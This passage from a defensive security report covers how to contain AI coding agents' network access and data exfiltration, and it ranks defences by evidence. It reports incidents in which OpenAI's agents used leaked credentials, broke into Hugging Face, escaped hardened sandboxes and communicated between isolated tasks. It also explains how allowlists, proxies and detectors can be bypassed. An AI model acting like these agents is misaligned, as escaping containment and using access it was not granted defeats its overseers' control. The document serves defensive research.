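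The SL5 draft builds the cap into hardware, so it still holds if other defences fail or nobody notices an attempt. Thiergart and colleagues say the cap depends on the model being much larger than the output that has to leave. They suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers before the answers cross the boundary, which reduces legitimate traffic and allows a lower cap.

For a typical coding agent, a cap mainly guards against copying a whole database or code collection. It is easy to apply, but if the operator sets it too low, it will also interrupt large legitimate uploads.

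### Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

An agent can't send out a key it can't read, but many agents can read far more keys than they need. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company, one of which had 12 keys in a start-up file. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-ons that give agents new abilities, found that information exposure accounted for 80.5% of the vulnerable add-ons. The software around the model adds whatever a program prints to the text the model reads, so a key printed in a routine message also reaches the model.

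Maiti's design gives the keys to a separate proxy, which adds them to approved requests. Kenney and colleagues tested a similar product made by their own company. They ran 16 checks from inside a sandbox, and all 16 gave the secure result. A request to GitHub succeeded, but the key did not appear in the sandbox's settings, in the file locations they checked, or in requests to three sites that repeat back whatever they receive. A connection to another service failed because its key was set up in the wrong form, though nothing leaked. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects or a compromised destination, and describe the study as small.

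The proxy protects the key but not the access the key provides. Kenney and colleagues scored each risk out of 25 before and after adding the proxy. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, and for prompt injection from 25 to 12. These scores are expert judgments, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because an agent with write access can still write. The proxy also doesn't stop an agent from using keys that strangers have left in public, which OpenAI's agents found and used.

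Tor's shared credentials for its cloud queue permitted very little. Operators can follow this example by giving an agent a read-only key or one limited to a single project.

### Anomaly detection and logs

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. Agent-Sentry, a system covered in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, learns from past runs what an agent normally does and flags runs that differ. In two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of successful injections and let 95.1% of harmless runs through, so it blocked about 49 of every 1,000 harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful injection, about one alarm in 53 would be real.

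A refused connection is a weak warning sign because it is common in innocent work. In Davidovich and colleagues' experiment, agents ran into the network rule in 500 of the 2,051 restricted runs with reliable records, and those runs averaged 10.5 refusals each. An operator who stopped every agent at its first refused connection would have stopped about a quarter of these ordinary runs. Operators would do better to treat a package site missing from the allowlist differently from a destination that no task should need, such as Tor on AISI's research network.

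Logs also help an operator find out, after a leak, what data left and which keys to revoke. NVIDIA advertises a record of every refused connection, while GitHub Next's firewall also records permitted traffic. The record of permitted traffic is more useful for leaks through a code host, because the filter lets those connections through. Logs may contain secrets, so Kenney and colleagues advise removing credentials before storing them.

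### What OpenAI changed after its incidents

In its August technical report, OpenAI said it was restricting outbound traffic from its research systems to a small set of approved destinations. High-risk work would have two separate layers of network control, one around each sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. OpenAI was also isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services such as the package service. It planned to test its controls automatically, use decoys to reveal intruders, detect unusual data volumes, and add a way to stop many tests at once. Much of this work was still under way.

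By October, OpenAI had gone further. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company's most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built an offline environment and used its strongest models to attack the boundaries. These agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

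This is better evidence about containment than a test with a fixed attack, because the attackers were highly capable and could look for new weaknesses. The results are also a reason not to rely on a sandbox alone. Ajeya Cotra of METR called that a "losing battle" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), since agents would be much more capable in six months. Security experts interviewed for Alspach's *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (2026) put more weight on isolation and said fully disconnected test environments may be essential. OpenAI has moved toward both approaches. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes combining sandboxes with alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The monitoring covers all internal uses of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model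 safeguards after security incident* (2026).

OpenAI now stops training automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, but that doesn't include the time they take to decide, which was part of the problem in September.

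These measures slowed OpenAI down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that one kind of training for its latest models was paused for two weeks, and that the largest planned run was still on hold at that point. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing during development at 20%. Few operators could run the same programme, but most could copy its separate layers of network control and its regular tests.

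It is much less clear how well the new controls work. OpenAI says that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI judged this after learning what the agents had done, and the figure does not show how often the monitoring would miss a different kind of leak. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) did not examine the planned fixes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators test whether developers' sandboxes and network rules work. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that rigorous, evidence-based safety arguments for training remain an aspiration.

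### Reviewing a coding agent's list

Suppose a company's coding agent can reach five services: its model provider, a code host, an issue tracker, a public package registry and a documentation site. The research and development agents that Maiti describes can reach only the first three kinds. For each service, the operator asks whether outsiders can write to it, whether it shares infrastructure with unrelated customers, and whether an internal copy could replace it.

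The model provider is the hardest entry to remove from the allowlist, because replacing it would mean running a model in-house. Outsiders can open accounts there, so the operator keeps the entry but has the proxy accept only the company's own account.

The operator can let the agent get source code and deliver changes without contacting the code host, where anyone can open an account. Before work begins, the operator places a copy of the project in the sandbox. When the agent finishes, a separate program outside the sandbox collects the changes and submits them for review. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends this kind of reviewable, reversible change.

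The issue tracker accepts bug reports from the public, so it could expose the agent to planted instructions as well as receive leaked data. The operator exports the one report the agent needs instead of giving it access to the tracker. This stops the agent from leaking data through the tracker, but the exported report could still contain planted instructions.

Anyone can publish on the package registry, so the operator replaces it with a read-only internal copy. Only the owner of the documentation site can write to it, but in this example the site is on a shared CDN, and a filter that reads only the SNI might let the agent reach other sites there. Giving the agent a downloaded copy of the documentation avoids this problem.

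| Service | Can outsiders write to it? | Does it share infrastructure? | Would an internal copy do? | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Yes, with their own accounts | Yes, with other customers | Only if the company runs its own model | Keep, with the company's account only |
| Code host | Yes | Yes, with other projects | Yes, with a separate step to submit changes | Remove |
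| Issue tracker | Yes, through public reports | Yes, with other customers | Yes, an export of the relevant report | Remove |
| Package registry | Yes | Yes, with other publishers | Yes, if agents can only read it | Replace |
| Documentation site | No | Yes, through a shared CDN | Yes, a download | Replace |

The sandbox now needs only one of the original five outside services, and it needs none if the software that calls the model runs outside it. The agent could still put a password in the code it hands over, so a scanner and a person should check the changes before the separate program publishes them.

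### Ranking the defences by evidence

The ranking is based on how strong the evidence is that each defence does its own job. A highly ranked defence can still leave a serious gap, and some defences may rank low only because they lack tests.

| Defence | Strength of evidence | Record against national-scale evaders | Evidence from agent systems | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No external connection | Strong | Iran's near-total shutdown stopped almost all ordinary traffic | OpenAI's own agents found weaknesses in its containment | High cost; hidden routes through other systems |
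| Allowlist, against unlisted destinations | Strong | Iran's list made evasion harder, but many people still got out | Blocked all 30 attempts in Lan and colleagues' test | Leaks through permitted services |
| TLS termination with name checks | Strong at CDNs, untested at operators' proxies | Ended fronting at CloudFront and Cloudflare | Vendors' descriptions | Cannot judge an honest request to a writable site |
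| Anomaly detection and logging | Moderate, with mixed results | Censors found many servers but also blocked innocent traffic | 94.3% of successful injections stopped in benchmarks; fast alerts in two incidents | False alarms and slow decisions |
| Credentials outside the agent | Moderate to weak | No close equivalent | 16 of 16 checks passed in a vendor's own test | The agent can still misuse its access |
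| Volume limits | Moderate to weak | Low capacity in Iran still let text through | Sound arithmetic, but no published trial with agents | Small secrets |
| Internal copies | Weak | Domestic services made foreign ones cheaper to block | OpenAI's package service became a way out | The copy may have its own route to the internet |
| Controlled name lookup | Weak | Iran blocked most lookups of one kind on one tested network | One incident in which open lookups let an agent out | Wildcards and programs that need direct lookups |
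| Limits by path, method and program | Weak | Censors could seldom read enough to use them | Vendors' descriptions | Ordinary page requests can carry data |
| Accounts in the operator's own tenant | Very weak | Amazon's account check is a distant precedent | One demonstration of the weakness they address | Public areas within the operator's account |
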